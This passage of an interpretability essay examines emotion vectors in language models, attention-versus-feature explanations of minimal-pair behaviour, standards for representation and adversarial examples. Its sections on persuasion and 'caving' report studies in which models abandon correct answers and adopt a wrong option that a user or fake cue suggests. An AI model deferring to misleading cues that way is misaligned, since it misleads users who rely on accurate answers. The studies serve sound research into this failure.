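The emotion vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current or coming phrase, and don't stay active for as long as a character feels that emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with 16 scenarios about two people who feel different emotions. When a later word such as "her" referred to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion was weak in the early layers and rose in the later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The word "her" has no emotional content, so attention must have brought the information from earlier positions.

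Sofroniew and colleagues also searched for a signal that persists at every token. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which speakers showed an emotion, hid it or talked about something unrelated. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data. They suggest that any lasting record may take a nonlinear form or exist only in the keys and values at earlier positions, from which attention can recall it when needed.

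They propose another role for attention in the preference experiment. The vectors predicted preferences about equally well at all depths, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Attention heads there might attend to the preferred option because of the positive emotion active at its tokens. If so, a high-level feature would cause the shift in attention, and finding that shift would not count against the feature. Both proposals are still hypotheses, because the evidence for them comes from the emotion vectors and not from the heads.

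### Replications on open models

Hong repeated the procedure on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a new set of 205,200 stories. For each of the six number templates, Hong measured how the activations along "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm" changed as the number increased, which gave 24 trends. Nineteen went in the expected direction, compared with the 12 or so that guessing would get right. Because trends within a template are not independent, this is weaker evidence than 24 separate tests would provide. The rank correlation with the number exceeded 0.7 in absolute value for 20 of the 24 trends, so at least one of the five unexpected trends was also strong.

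The steering results did not replicate in Llama. The table compares Llama's results with the original ones, using "content" as the positive emotion for Llama because Hong's 35 vectors did not include "blissful".

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with preference, positive emotion | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with preference, "hostile" | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| Elo change from adding the positive emotion | +212 | −4.6 |
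| Elo change from adding "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |
| Correlation between prediction and steering effect | 0.85 | −0.962 |

Only 3 of the 35 vectors moved Llama's preferences in the expected direction. Hong regards the strong negative correlation as evidence of causal structure. Positive emotions made Llama sharply lower its scores for unsafe and unpleasant activities, so Hong attributes the negative sign to safety training. But the direction of the effect was the main prediction, and a change of five Elo points shifts an even choice by less than one percentage point. Part of the failure may come from the choice of layer, because Hong steered at a single layer two thirds of the way through the network, and steering in Claude had worked well only in the middle layers. An earlier, smaller run on the same Llama model had found the expected direction for all ten emotions it checked.

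In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) extracted the 171 vectors from Google's Gemma 2 27B, a base model with no training as an assistant. The main axis along which the vectors differ had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.81 for Claude. A second axis had a correlation of 0.67 with ratings of intensity, compared with 0.66 for Claude. Hollowell does not count the second result as a replication, because it appeared only with the full set of emotions and in later layers.

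Much of this structure needs very little computation. Hollowell also built vectors by averaging the embeddings of the words in the stories, before any layer had run. The main axis still correlated with pleasantness at 0.48, and "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.960, compared with 0.987 at the layer used for the main results. A sensible arrangement of emotion vectors is therefore weak evidence that a model understands emotional situations. The dose test doesn't have this weakness, because the embedding of the colon is the same for every dose.

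Hollowell also searched 25 million tokens of ordinary text for the token that most activated each vector. For 90 of the 171 vectors, it was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Numbers were the largest group, with 36 vectors, but they were mostly digits in the tags that replace people's names in anonymised chats, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed", rather than quantities. Random directions peaked on these kinds of tokens even more often, and the passages around the emotion vectors' peaks usually fit the emotion. Even so, the most active token is a poor guide to what a vector represents, and a digit can strongly activate an emotion vector for reasons unrelated to its size.

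The Gemma study did not test steering, and Hollowell lists the token-by-token results, including the comparison of 1000 and 8000 mg, as not yet replicated in Gemma. An attempt to recognise emotions in twelve short scenarios failed under its original scoring because the intended emotion was never the strongest match. After seeing this failure, Hollowell added a correction for each vector's average level, which put the intended emotion in the top 15 for all twelve scenarios. The readings also came from the end of the user's message, which was the less informative position in Claude.

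Even GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, has a direction that separates frightening situations from calm ones. An informal experiment derived it from 40 pairs of situations described without emotion words, such as standing at the edge of a rooftop and standing at the edge of a meadow. New pairs fell on the correct sides at all twelve layers. Separation in the first layer suggests that individual words like "midnight" and "sunset" accounted for much of the difference. Strong steering along this direction mostly made the model repeat sentences such as "I was so confused". Directions that separate emotional texts therefore look common, but these results add little evidence about what happens when only a dose changes.

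### Number size and attention to the number

If the model represents how large a number is, and the emotion vectors partly overlap with that representation, "afraid" activation would rise with the dose even if the model didn't represent Tylenol as potentially dangerous. Hong's rank correlations can't rule this out, because they measure only whether the activation keeps rising or falling as the number grows. The shape of the curve would be more informative. Both 500 and 1000 mg are ordinary doses, so a representation of danger should change little between them and much more between 1000 and 8000 mg.

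The neutral dialogues included questions about mathematics and programming, so they may have removed some of this overlap, but only if number size was among the main ways activations varied across those dialogues. A more direct control would keep the numbers and change what they measure. If "afraid" rose as much between "I just walked 1000 steps" and "I just walked 8000 steps" as it did with Tylenol, number size would be enough to explain the Tylenol result. Hong's total of 19 out of 24 combines all six templates, so it doesn't show whether the trend reverses when a larger number is good news.

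Extra attention to the number could also produce the same readings. Suppose one attention head at the colon copies information from the number's position, and this information contributes 0.2 along the "afraid" vector whatever the dose. The other positions contribute nothing. If the head gives the number 10% of its attention for 1000 mg and 40% for 8000 mg, its output along "afraid" rises from 0.02 to 0.08, although the copied information is identical.

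For this to happen, the number's position would have to contain something related to fear at both doses. That is possible, because "I just took" followed by a number already suggests a drug. Something would also have to make the head give 8000 more weight. The number's unusual size might be enough, or the model might first have to represent the amount as dangerous for this drug, and then the explanation would again depend on a high-level feature. The published readings give the total at the colon and don't separate the effect of the attention weights from that of the information copied. Running the 8000 mg prompt with the attention weights saved from the 1000 mg prompt would show how much of the rise in "afraid" remains without the change in attention.

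## The case that shifts in attention are enough

An attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, so its output can change when only the attention weights change and the vectors stay the same. The strongest argument that shifts in attention are enough to explain a model's different responses to near-identical inputs starts from this fact, because it requires no assumption about which concepts the model represents.

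### Splitting a change into three parts

The output is a weighted sum of values, which Galassi, Lippi and Torroni (2019), in *Attention in Natural Language Processing*, describe as the most common design for attention models. Let $a_j$ be the weight on position $j$ in the first run, and let $v_j$ be what the head would write if it attended only to that position. A $\Delta$ marks the change from the first run to the second. The head's output in the second run is $\sum_j (a_j+\Delta a_j)(v_j+\Delta v_j)$, and subtracting its output in the first run leaves three terms:

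$$\Delta\,\mathrm{head} = \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta a_j\, v_j}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{\sum_j a_j\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{value}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \Delta a_j\, \Delta v_j}_{\text{joint}}$$

The attention term multiplies the change in weights by the old values, and the value term multiplies the old weights by the change in values. The joint term multiplies the two changes, so a position contributes to it only if both its weight and its value changed.

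Suppose a head can attend to two earlier tokens. Copying from one pushes the model towards "yes" by 2, and copying from the other pushes it towards "no" by 2.

| | "Yes" token | "No" token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 | 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Second run | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.7 × (−2) = −1.4 | −0.8 |

The output changes by −1.6, entirely because of the attention term. If this head's output determines the network's answer, the answer flips from "yes" to "no", even though what the head can copy from each token hasn't changed. The shift in attention doesn't have to be large. With two tokens, softmax gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 when their attention scores differ by about 0.85, so raising the lower score by about 1.7 relative to the other swaps the weights.

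In real pairs, the attention weights are rarely the only thing that changes. If the value at the "yes" token also falls from 2 to 1, the second run's output is −1.1 and the total change is −1.9. The attention term is still −1.6, the value term is −0.7 and the joint term is +0.4. Attention's share of the difference now depends on whether the weights or the values are changed first. Changing the weights first moves the output by −1.6, but changing them after the values moves it by only −1.2. The two orders give the same share only when the joint term is zero.

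The split also covers only one head in one layer. Values in a later layer depend on the outputs of heads in earlier layers, so a change in the value term may have begun as a shift in attention in one of those layers.

### A strict claim and a moderate one

A strict version of the attention account is that shifts in attention explain the whole difference between two responses, with no high-level feature involved. A moderate version is only that such shifts can explain a difference, so the difference alone does not prove that the network represents the concept the researcher varied.

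The two-token example establishes the moderate claim in principle. Whether the claim matters in practice depends on how often trained models behave like the example. The strict claim is harder to establish, because a high-level feature could have caused the change in attention scores. No one appears to have defended the strict claim in print. The researchers who report the largest effects of attention also look for features that direct it, and several have found some.

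### Copying a name

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Kamath and colleagues traced the name from its first appearance to the output through a small set of attention heads. They then weakened a feature for names of aunts and uncles at the "Sally" token, but only where those heads computed their attention scores, so the name itself was still available for copying. After this edit, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for an aunt.

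The researchers had to edit between 3% and 10% of the model's attention heads, partly because other heads compensated when the edited ones stopped attending to the name. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect.

Suppose two inputs both begin "Aunt Sally and Uncle Bob came to dinner. Afterwards I thanked", and one ends with "Aunt" and the other with "Uncle". Only the last token differs, so the vectors at "Sally" and "Bob" are identical in both runs at every layer. If an attention head copies "Sally" in one run and "Bob" in the other, the difference must come from its attention weights. The different answers would not show that the model had encoded something new about Sally.

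This case supports the moderate claim and counts against the strict one. The heads found the right name using a feature that represents a meaning, "name of an aunt or uncle". Kamath and colleagues also say that attention to "Sally" is not a useful explanation without knowing why the model attended there.

### Few weights, large effects

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) showed earlier, in *Competition of Mechanisms*, that a handful of attention weights can control an answer. They gave models 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model could either repeat "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. GPT-2 ranked the true answer above the false one in only 4% of cases, and Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model, did so in 30%. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the attention weight on the false word by five in two GPT-2 heads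 and three Pythia heads, the figure rose to 50% in both models.

More attention to "Google" made the model answer "Apple" more often because the edited heads lower the score of the word they attend to. Other heads attend to the same word and raise its score. An attention plot would show that both groups attend to "Google", but not that they have opposite effects on its score.

The edit was also stronger than anything the model could produce by itself. Ortu and colleagues applied it after softmax without changing the other weights, so any edited weight above 0.2 ended up greater than 1. They chose the factor of five from four candidates because it gave the most true answers. The experiment shows that these weights can control the answer, but not that two ordinary prompts would differ that much in them.

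*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about shifts that ordinary text produces. The researchers placed either a persuasive appeal for a wrong option or a neutral sentence before the same four-option factual question. Among the questions where the appeal changed a correct answer to the wrong one it recommended, one or two attention heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect in each of four models.

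In Llama-3 8B, the main head's outputs fall into four clusters, one for each option. A successful appeal moves the output from the correct option's cluster to the recommended option's, and few outputs fall between clusters. Sun and colleagues also compared what the head would copy from each option's tokens with what it wrote when the model chose that option. The cosine similarity exceeded 0.99, so the head seems to do little more than copy the option it attends to, as in the two-token example but with four options. Restoring only the head's original attention weights raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 for restoring its whole output.

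Sun and colleagues make the moderate claim that rerouted attention is "a major mechanism" of persuasion. They trace it to a direction at the option tokens that controls which option the head attends to. Multiple-choice questions suit the attention account unusually well, because the model only has to select an answer that is already in the prompt. It is not yet known whether the same heads determine free-form answers.

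### Cues that make models abandon correct answers

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied a wider range of misleading text. They gave models multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, each with and without a cue pointing to a wrong option. The cue could be a user's suggestion ("I think the answer is B"), a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an earlier example of the same question with the wrong label. They say a model caves if it answers correctly without the cue and picks the cued option with it. Chat-trained models caved in 4% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the cue.

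To find the heads responsible, Gupta and colleagues took each head's output at the last token from the run without the cue and patched it into the run with the cue. They ranked the heads by how many correct answers this restored, then patched the top-ranked heads all at once on answers they had mostly not used for the ranking.

| Model | Correct answers restored, 8 heads | 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
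| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads restored at most 8%. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, seven heads restored 80% of the answers that a user's suggestion had changed. The four kinds of cue also share most of these heads. In the two models they tested, Gupta and colleagues left one kind of cue out of the ranking, and the selected heads still restored 60% to 98% of the answers that kind had changed. The strongest heads in Llama and OLMo are in the same positions as the heads Sun and colleagues found.

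These figures locate the effect in a few heads. But each patch replaced a head's whole output, so the figures can't show whether the cue changed the heads' attention weights, the values they copied, or both.

Some of the attention that looks like direct evidence of a shift in attention weights is a consequence of the model's choice. Gupta and colleagues call a head a reader if, from the last token, its strongest attention most often falls on the letter of the cued option. In two open models, Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the readers' strongest attention fell on that letter in 66% to 91% of the cases where the model gave in to the cue, and in 14% to 18% of those where it resisted. But the letter also appears in the list of options, and heads may attend to it because the model is already about to choose it. With no cue in the prompt, the readers' strongest attention still fell on that letter in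 22% to 47% of the cases where the model picked it, compared with 4% where the model answered correctly.

The readers also mattered less than you would expect from the attention plots. Patching the listed readers one at a time restored almost no answers in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and neither did patching two of the three listed readers in Llama. Much of the effect came from heads that usually attended most strongly elsewhere.

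### Swapping attention between two versions of a model

Gupta and colleagues tested attention weights more directly by comparing two stages in the training of the same model. The developers of Tulu and OLMo released a version trained on preferences between answers, and a later version with a final stage of reinforcement learning. The later version is usually more susceptible, meaning that a cue raises the probability of the wrong option more. In each version, Gupta and colleagues replaced the attention weights in all heads of six middle layers with those the other version had produced on the same prompt. Each version computed everything else with its own parameters.

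When the cue was a user suggesting an answer, the swap moved each version's susceptibility 72% to 73% of the way to the other's level in Tulu, and 61% to 62% in OLMo. The earlier version became more susceptible and the later one less. The first controls failed in Tulu because random sets of layers that included an important head in layer 17 moved susceptibility almost as much. Gupta and colleagues then drew 20 new random sets for each model, leaving out the middle layers and any layers with heads they had already identified. None of these sets moved susceptibility by as much as 30%.

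This is strong evidence that attention weights account for most of a behavioural difference, though the difference is between two versions of a model on one prompt, not between two prompts in one model. The difference is also small. In one set of these questions, the later version's susceptibility was only about 0.06 higher, on a scale where 1 would mean that the cue raised the probability of the wrong option from 0 to 1. Values also contributed, since swapping them while keeping the version's own attention weights moved susceptibility 33% to 38% of the way to the other version's level in Tulu and 21% to 28% in OLMo.

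In a narrower test, Gupta and colleagues adjusted the readers' attention to the cue until the readers favoured the cued letter as often as in the other version. This moved susceptibility a little over a third of the way to that version's level in OLMo, but did not move it in Tulu. Although the Tulu readers' attention to the cued letter rose with susceptibility, the readers did not cause the change.

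### What the cue's wording contributed

To separate the effect of a sentence's meaning from the effect of the letter it mentions, Gupta and colleagues wrote a cue in which the user disclaims any knowledge of the subject, admits that the guess is very probably mistaken, and still suggests an option. Gemma-2-2B chose the named option on 71% of 80 questions, compared with 14% without a cue and 84% after a plain "I think the answer is". The disclaimer therefore removed less than a fifth of the suggestion's effect. It should have removed most of it if the model were deferring to a user it represents as knowledgeable, which a researcher might have concluded from comparing only the plain suggestion with no suggestion.

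Gupta and colleagues also reduced the attention that every layer of Gemma-2-2B gave to the plain suggestion. At a tenth of normal attention, the model chose the suggested wrong option 31% of the time instead of 84%. The same change removed about three quarters of the benefit of a correct suggestion. At zero attention, the model chose the wrong option about as often as it did with no suggestion. This last result is consistent with any account, since a model that cannot attend to a sentence cannot use its meaning either. The gradual decline is only slightly more informative, because a model that attends less to the suggestion also copies less of its content forward.

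The study also contains evidence of a change in representation. A version of Llama-3.1-8B without chat training seldom followed the cue when the prompt was in chat format. Gupta and colleagues took the average difference between its activations and those of a chat-trained version on prompts without cues, and added that direction to the first model's activations at an early layer. That model then chose the cued option 87% of the time, up from 18%, while adding a random direction left the rate unchanged. It is unclear what the direction represents, but it may encode something like "this is a conversation with an assistant", in which case a fairly high-level feature would determine whether the model follows cues at all.

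### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had argued about how much attention weights reveal long before these studies. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) objected to the common practice of highlighting the words with the largest weights as the reason for a prediction. They mainly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer before the output. Recurrent networks are an older design that processes text word by word.

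Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output was to the word, and how much the output changed when the word was deleted. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and sensitivity averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then replaced the attention weights while leaving the rest of the trained network unchanged. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste". They found a very different set of weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction the same. Even shuffling the weights at random often changed the output very little. In some datasets, such as hospital records of patients with diabetes, a few words were strong evidence of the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

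Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the inference from replaced weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained model would produce them. A second explanation also doesn't make the first one false, particularly when a model can combine some 179 words into a single yes-or-no score in many ways.

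Their own experiments showed that the answer depends on the task. On one set of news articles, a model with equal weights on every word scored 0.960 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, against 0.964 with learned weights. Learning the weights barely improved the score, so replacing them could hardly have mattered. They also gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. For diabetes, this network scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The learned weights therefore held information about which words mattered. For anaemia, however, the deliberately different weights did as well as the learned ones.

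Later work suggests that convincing alternative attention weights are harder to find outside classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) describes a method for training models to have different attention weights but similar outputs. The method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

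The dispute established that a large attention weight, or a change in one, is weak evidence of cause by itself, but not that attention is irrelevant. In the three-part split, the changes in the weights sum to zero because the weights always add up to one, so the attention term vanishes if every position holds the same value. If both tokens in the example had pushed towards "no" by 2, the output would have been −2 under either set of weights. Recurrent networks come close to this situation because each word's vector also contains information from the words around it. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing weakened the agreement between attention and other measures of importance, and the agreement was much stronger in simpler networks without it.

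Transformers also mix information between positions, so the attention account of the Tylenol prompts has the same problem. A plot of heads at the colon giving more weight to 8000 than to 1000 would not show that the shift caused the warning. The positions competing for attention would also have to hold values that push the reply in different directions.

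## What a difference in behaviour proves about representation

When a network gives two different outputs, something inside it must also have differed. This holds even in the two-token example, where only the attention weights change, because the head then writes a different vector into the residual stream. So on both accounts, near-identical inputs can produce different internal states. The accounts differ on whether such a state represents the concept the researcher varied, and part of that difference is about what "represents" means.

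### The part that is certain

Let $h(x)$ be all the activations at some layer for the input $x$, at every token position, and let $g$ be everything the network computes after that layer. The output is then

$$F(x) = g(h(x))$$

If $h(x_1)$ and $h(x_2)$ were the same, $g$ would return the same result for both. So if $F(x_1) \neq F(x_2)$, then $h(x_1) \neq h(x_2)$. This argument assumes a deterministic network. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the comparison should use logits rather than replies. $h$ must also include the activations at every position, because later layers can draw on any of them. At a single position, such as "took" in the Tylenol prompts, the two runs may have identical activations in every layer.

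In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) say that a model's behaviour is, by definition, a function of its internal representation. But they also point out that the behaviour may respond to the right property of the input even though the internal concepts don't.

The conclusion that the model encodes the two inputs differently is certain because it is so limited. It holds even for the embeddings, before any layer has run, where the changed token may be the only difference. It would also hold for a lookup table with one stored answer per question.

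A model might answer the two banana questions as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, with "Yes" for yellow and "No" for red. The state that differs between the questions might register only the word "yellow", or some formatting that the yes-questions happened to share. It might also register a statistical pattern in text that nobody has a word for, or that the colour fits the fruit, which is the concept the researcher had in mind. Any of these could produce the same two answers.

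*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an introduction for interpretability researchers, explains philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, and its content, what that state represents. Different outputs prove that the vehicles differ, but they don't show what those vehicles represent. The distinction is easy to miss because well-known interpretability papers use "feature" both for detectors inside the network and for things in a picture, such as a dog's head.

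### What it takes to represent something

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives a fictional example in which GPT-3 reads "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and takes the patient to be the unwell one. When "he" replaces "she", it picks the doctor. A natural hypothesis is that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male. Harding argues that nobody can test this hypothesis without first deciding what would make it true.

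Some researchers use the word "representation" very loosely. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers use it. In its loosest sense, any state that varies with the input represents the input, just as a person's heart rate represents excitement. Any network that answered the two banana questions differently would then represent something about them, but the same state would represent many things at once. The paper gives the example of a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one, which in this sense represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture.

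Harding proposes three stricter standards for representation, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also adopts. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and an activation must be able to misrepresent the property.

Information has a standard measure. For a property $Z$ and activations $h$, it is

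$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the activation. Let $Z$ be whether the colour fits the fruit. If the only inputs are the two banana questions, in equal numbers, a state that registers just the colour word carries a full bit about fit, because yellow always fits and red never does. Now add the same two questions about strawberries. Yellow fits half the time and so does red, so the colour word leaves a full bit of uncertainty, and the same state carries zero bits about fit.

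A probe can give a lower limit on how much information the activations carry, because its expected cross-entropy can't be smaller than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. If a probe for fit had an expected cross-entropy of 0.2 bits on the four questions, the activations would carry at least 0.8 bits about fit. They would have to combine the colour with the fruit somehow, although four memorised answers would be enough for that. Testing more fruits and colours would make memorisation a less plausible explanation.

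However, even tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that a system can carry a great deal of information about a variable without having any state that represents it. The use standard therefore requires later computation to depend on the state because of what the state carries information about. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, explains the difference with a map of Toronto. Someone who finds their way with the map uses its information about the streets, while someone who can only soak up spilled milk with it does not, even though the map has an effect. In the banana case, erasing the information about whether the colour fits the fruit, while leaving the information about the colour and the fruit intact, should reduce the model's answers to guesswork.

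Lovering and Pavlick found that the information probes read from a model's activations may not be the information the model uses. They taught image classifiers made-up names, such as "dax", for combinations of shape, layout and outline. On minimal pairs, the models gave the right name about 98% of the time. Probes could also read each property from the activations. But when Lovering and Pavlick removed a property from the activations, so that the probes mostly could no longer detect it, the models still distinguished the names that depended on it far more often than chance. Either the models relied on a different part of the activations from the probes, or the method had not fully removed the property. The method removes only information that a linear classifier can read, and they could not rule out the second explanation.

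The misrepresentation standard exists because a mere correlation can't be wrong. Baker and colleagues discuss a brain area that responds to faces and suppose, for the sake of argument, that it responds the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. One could say that its activity represents "a face or something like one", in which case it is never wrong. Calling the response to an outlet an error requires assuming that the area's function is to detect faces.

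The same problem arises if a user asks the banana model whether a banana from a red-skinned variety is red, and the model answers "No". If the internal state means "the colour doesn't fit", the state is wrong, and that error explains the answer. If it means "the words 'banana' and 'red' occur together", the state is correct and the mistake lies in how the network uses it. Harding's test is to move the state towards the true value, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the answer improves. An improvement would show that the state caused the error, but we could expect it on either reading. Choosing between them requires a view of what the state is for, and the most natural candidate is answering the question correctly.

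*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes error part of the definition of representation, and applies that definition to a network that detects almost perfectly whether two inputs are the same. When the network treats two different inputs as the same, the misrepresentation helps explain its wrong output. Yetman's conditions, by contrast, don't mention misrepresentation. They require the information to support robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't disturb. The behaviour need not be successful, because a person who always reads a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost while still using the map.

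A minimal pair shows only that the model responds to one change, so it is useful to test robustness too. If the banana model represents whether the colour fits, its answer should stay the same when the question changes but the fit does not, for example when the question becomes "Are bananas yellow?"

### Which standard each account relies on

The feature account, which relies mainly on information, treats a consistent difference across pairs as evidence that a state tracks the concept, and the change in output as evidence that the network uses it. The second inference has a respectable precedent in biology. In some studies, frogs reportedly tried to catch cardboard cutouts that resembled worms only in general shape and movement. Baker and colleagues consider it natural to infer that frogs detect prey using only those properties. If the frogs had ignored the cutouts, that would have been some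 evidence that they used a property of worms that the cutouts lacked.

The frogs also show the limits of this inference. Researchers have known for decades which part of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and controls its attempts to catch prey, but they still debate what the activity there represents. The inference also fails if an unnatural stimulus triggers a different mechanism from the normal one, as an odd question about a red banana could do in a model.

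On the attention account, the network may not use the concept at all. An internal state might track whether the colour fits while the answer depends on how much weight a head gives to some token. But attention weights are internal quantities too. Suppose that, across many fruits and colours, a head gives the fruit's name 70% of its attention when the colour fits and 30% when it doesn't, and the answer depends on that weight. The weight then carries information about fit, and the network uses that information. By those two standards, the attention pattern would be part of how the network represents fit, and the accounts would differ only on where the representation is.

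The attention account is a real alternative when the attention weights follow something simpler than the concept, such as the colour word alone. If the test includes both bananas and strawberries, a head that follows only the colour word would respond to "yellow" in the same way for either fruit, so its weights could not explain correct answers for both.

### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are the extreme case of different responses to near-identical inputs. An attacker alters an image so slightly that a person sees no change, and a classifier that labelled it "dog" now labels it "cat". The classifier is sensitive to the alteration, but the alteration doesn't match any obvious concept that the classifier could be representing.

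A classifier that changes its answer when an image is altered imperceptibly may still be responding to a real pattern. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers use patterns that help predict the label but are easy to disturb. Gorton and Lewis (2025) summarise evidence for this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. If researchers alter images of dogs so that a classifier classifies them as cats, label them "cat" and do the same for other classes, a network trained on these images learns to classify ordinary images correctly. The alterations must therefore contain something that correlates with real cats, even though people can't see it. The network's response would then depend on a property that people have no name for.

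Gorton and Lewis attribute adversarial examples at least partly to superposition. Because feature directions overlap, an attacker can activate a target feature indirectly by pushing many others:

$$\text{false activation} = \sum_i \delta_i\, \epsilon_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the push on feature $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is its overlap with the target. A push of 0.05 on a feature with an overlap of 0.05 adds only 0.0025, which the network can normally filter out, but two hundred such pushes together add 0.5.

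Among toy networks that had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, those with more superposition, or overlap between features, were generally easier to attack. Training networks to resist attacks reduced their superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already reported that vulnerability rises with superposition, but left open how much this explains adversarial vulnerability in real networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to superposition.

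The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because nobody can set its superposition by hand. Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy for superposition. They found lower error in versions of the model trained to resist attacks, which suggests less superposition. One strong attack also raised the average number of active latents in the last stage from 126 to 351, which is what we would expect if the attack changed many features at once.

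If the classifier exploits fragile but predictive patterns, it has detected a real property of the dog image that people don't notice. If overlapping features are responsible, its "cat" feature may have switched on without a cat, so the network represents cats and has misrepresented this image. Gorton and Lewis think the two explanations can be combined, because the overlapping features are useful for classification. Either way, the pair of images doesn't reveal the concept by itself. Adversarial examples therefore show that the simple inference can fail, but not how often it fails for ordinary minimal pairs, because attackers deliberately search for changes that cause errors and a researcher who replaces "yellow" with "red" does not.

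### Similar states with different predictions

The distance between a network's internal states for two inputs may not show how differently it interprets them. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tested this on words with two meanings, such as "bank" and "mouse". They placed each word in two sentences and compared the model's states at that word in every layer, using cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way. In Qwen2.5-32B, the median distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42 in the late ones. But the next-token predictions, estimated from the state at each layer, differed most in the late layers. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B showed a similar pattern.

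This is consistent with the determinism argument, because the states became more similar but not identical. A tiny difference can matter if the output is sensitive to it. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of only about 0.02. But if the logit difference between two possible answers is five times the second entry, it is 5 for one vector and −5 for the other, so the probability of the first answer, relative to the second, falls from 99.3% to 0.7%. Similar activations are therefore weak evidence that a network fails to distinguish two concepts.

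The study is weaker evidence about word meanings than the overall pattern suggests. One example contrasts "The bank of the river" with "I need to go to the bank". A left-to-right model has processed only "The" before the first "bank", so its state at that word can't reflect the river. In many other examples, the clarifying context does come first, as in "grizzly bear", but the sentences also differ in other ways. For Llama, Scott and colleagues found that reordering a sentence changed a word's state much less than using the word in a different sense did. This rules out word order as the whole explanation, but not differences in the surrounding words.

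They also swapped states between more closely matched sentences, such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". After a swap in the late layers, about 95% of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the state came from. These two sentences differ only in the last word, so a swap can have an effect only at that word. As in the determinism argument, replacing that word's state near the end of the network almost guarantees the other sentence's predictions. The swap shows that the remaining difference between the states affects the predictions, but not that it represents a sense of "bank".

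### The same task with different success

Different behaviour can also arise when a concept is present in both runs. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated why rewording a prompt can change a model's accuracy on the same task, in one case by a factor of four. They compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with lists of examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and identifying the maker of a product.

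Some attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had outputs that could be translated into words for the task itself. One head's output gave "cities" for capitals, and another's gave "opposite" for antonyms. On average, the two styles of prompt shared 73% of these heads, counting only prompts the model answered correctly. The criterion was fairly loose, since a head counted if one of its top ten words described the task in at least 10% of the prompts.

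When the model answered incorrectly, fewer of these heads were active and their outputs were weaker. Yang and colleagues corrected some of the answers by replacing the weak outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. The internal difference between success and failure was therefore at least partly a matter of degree. A researcher who saw only the answers might have concluded that the model recognised the task in one prompt and not in the other.

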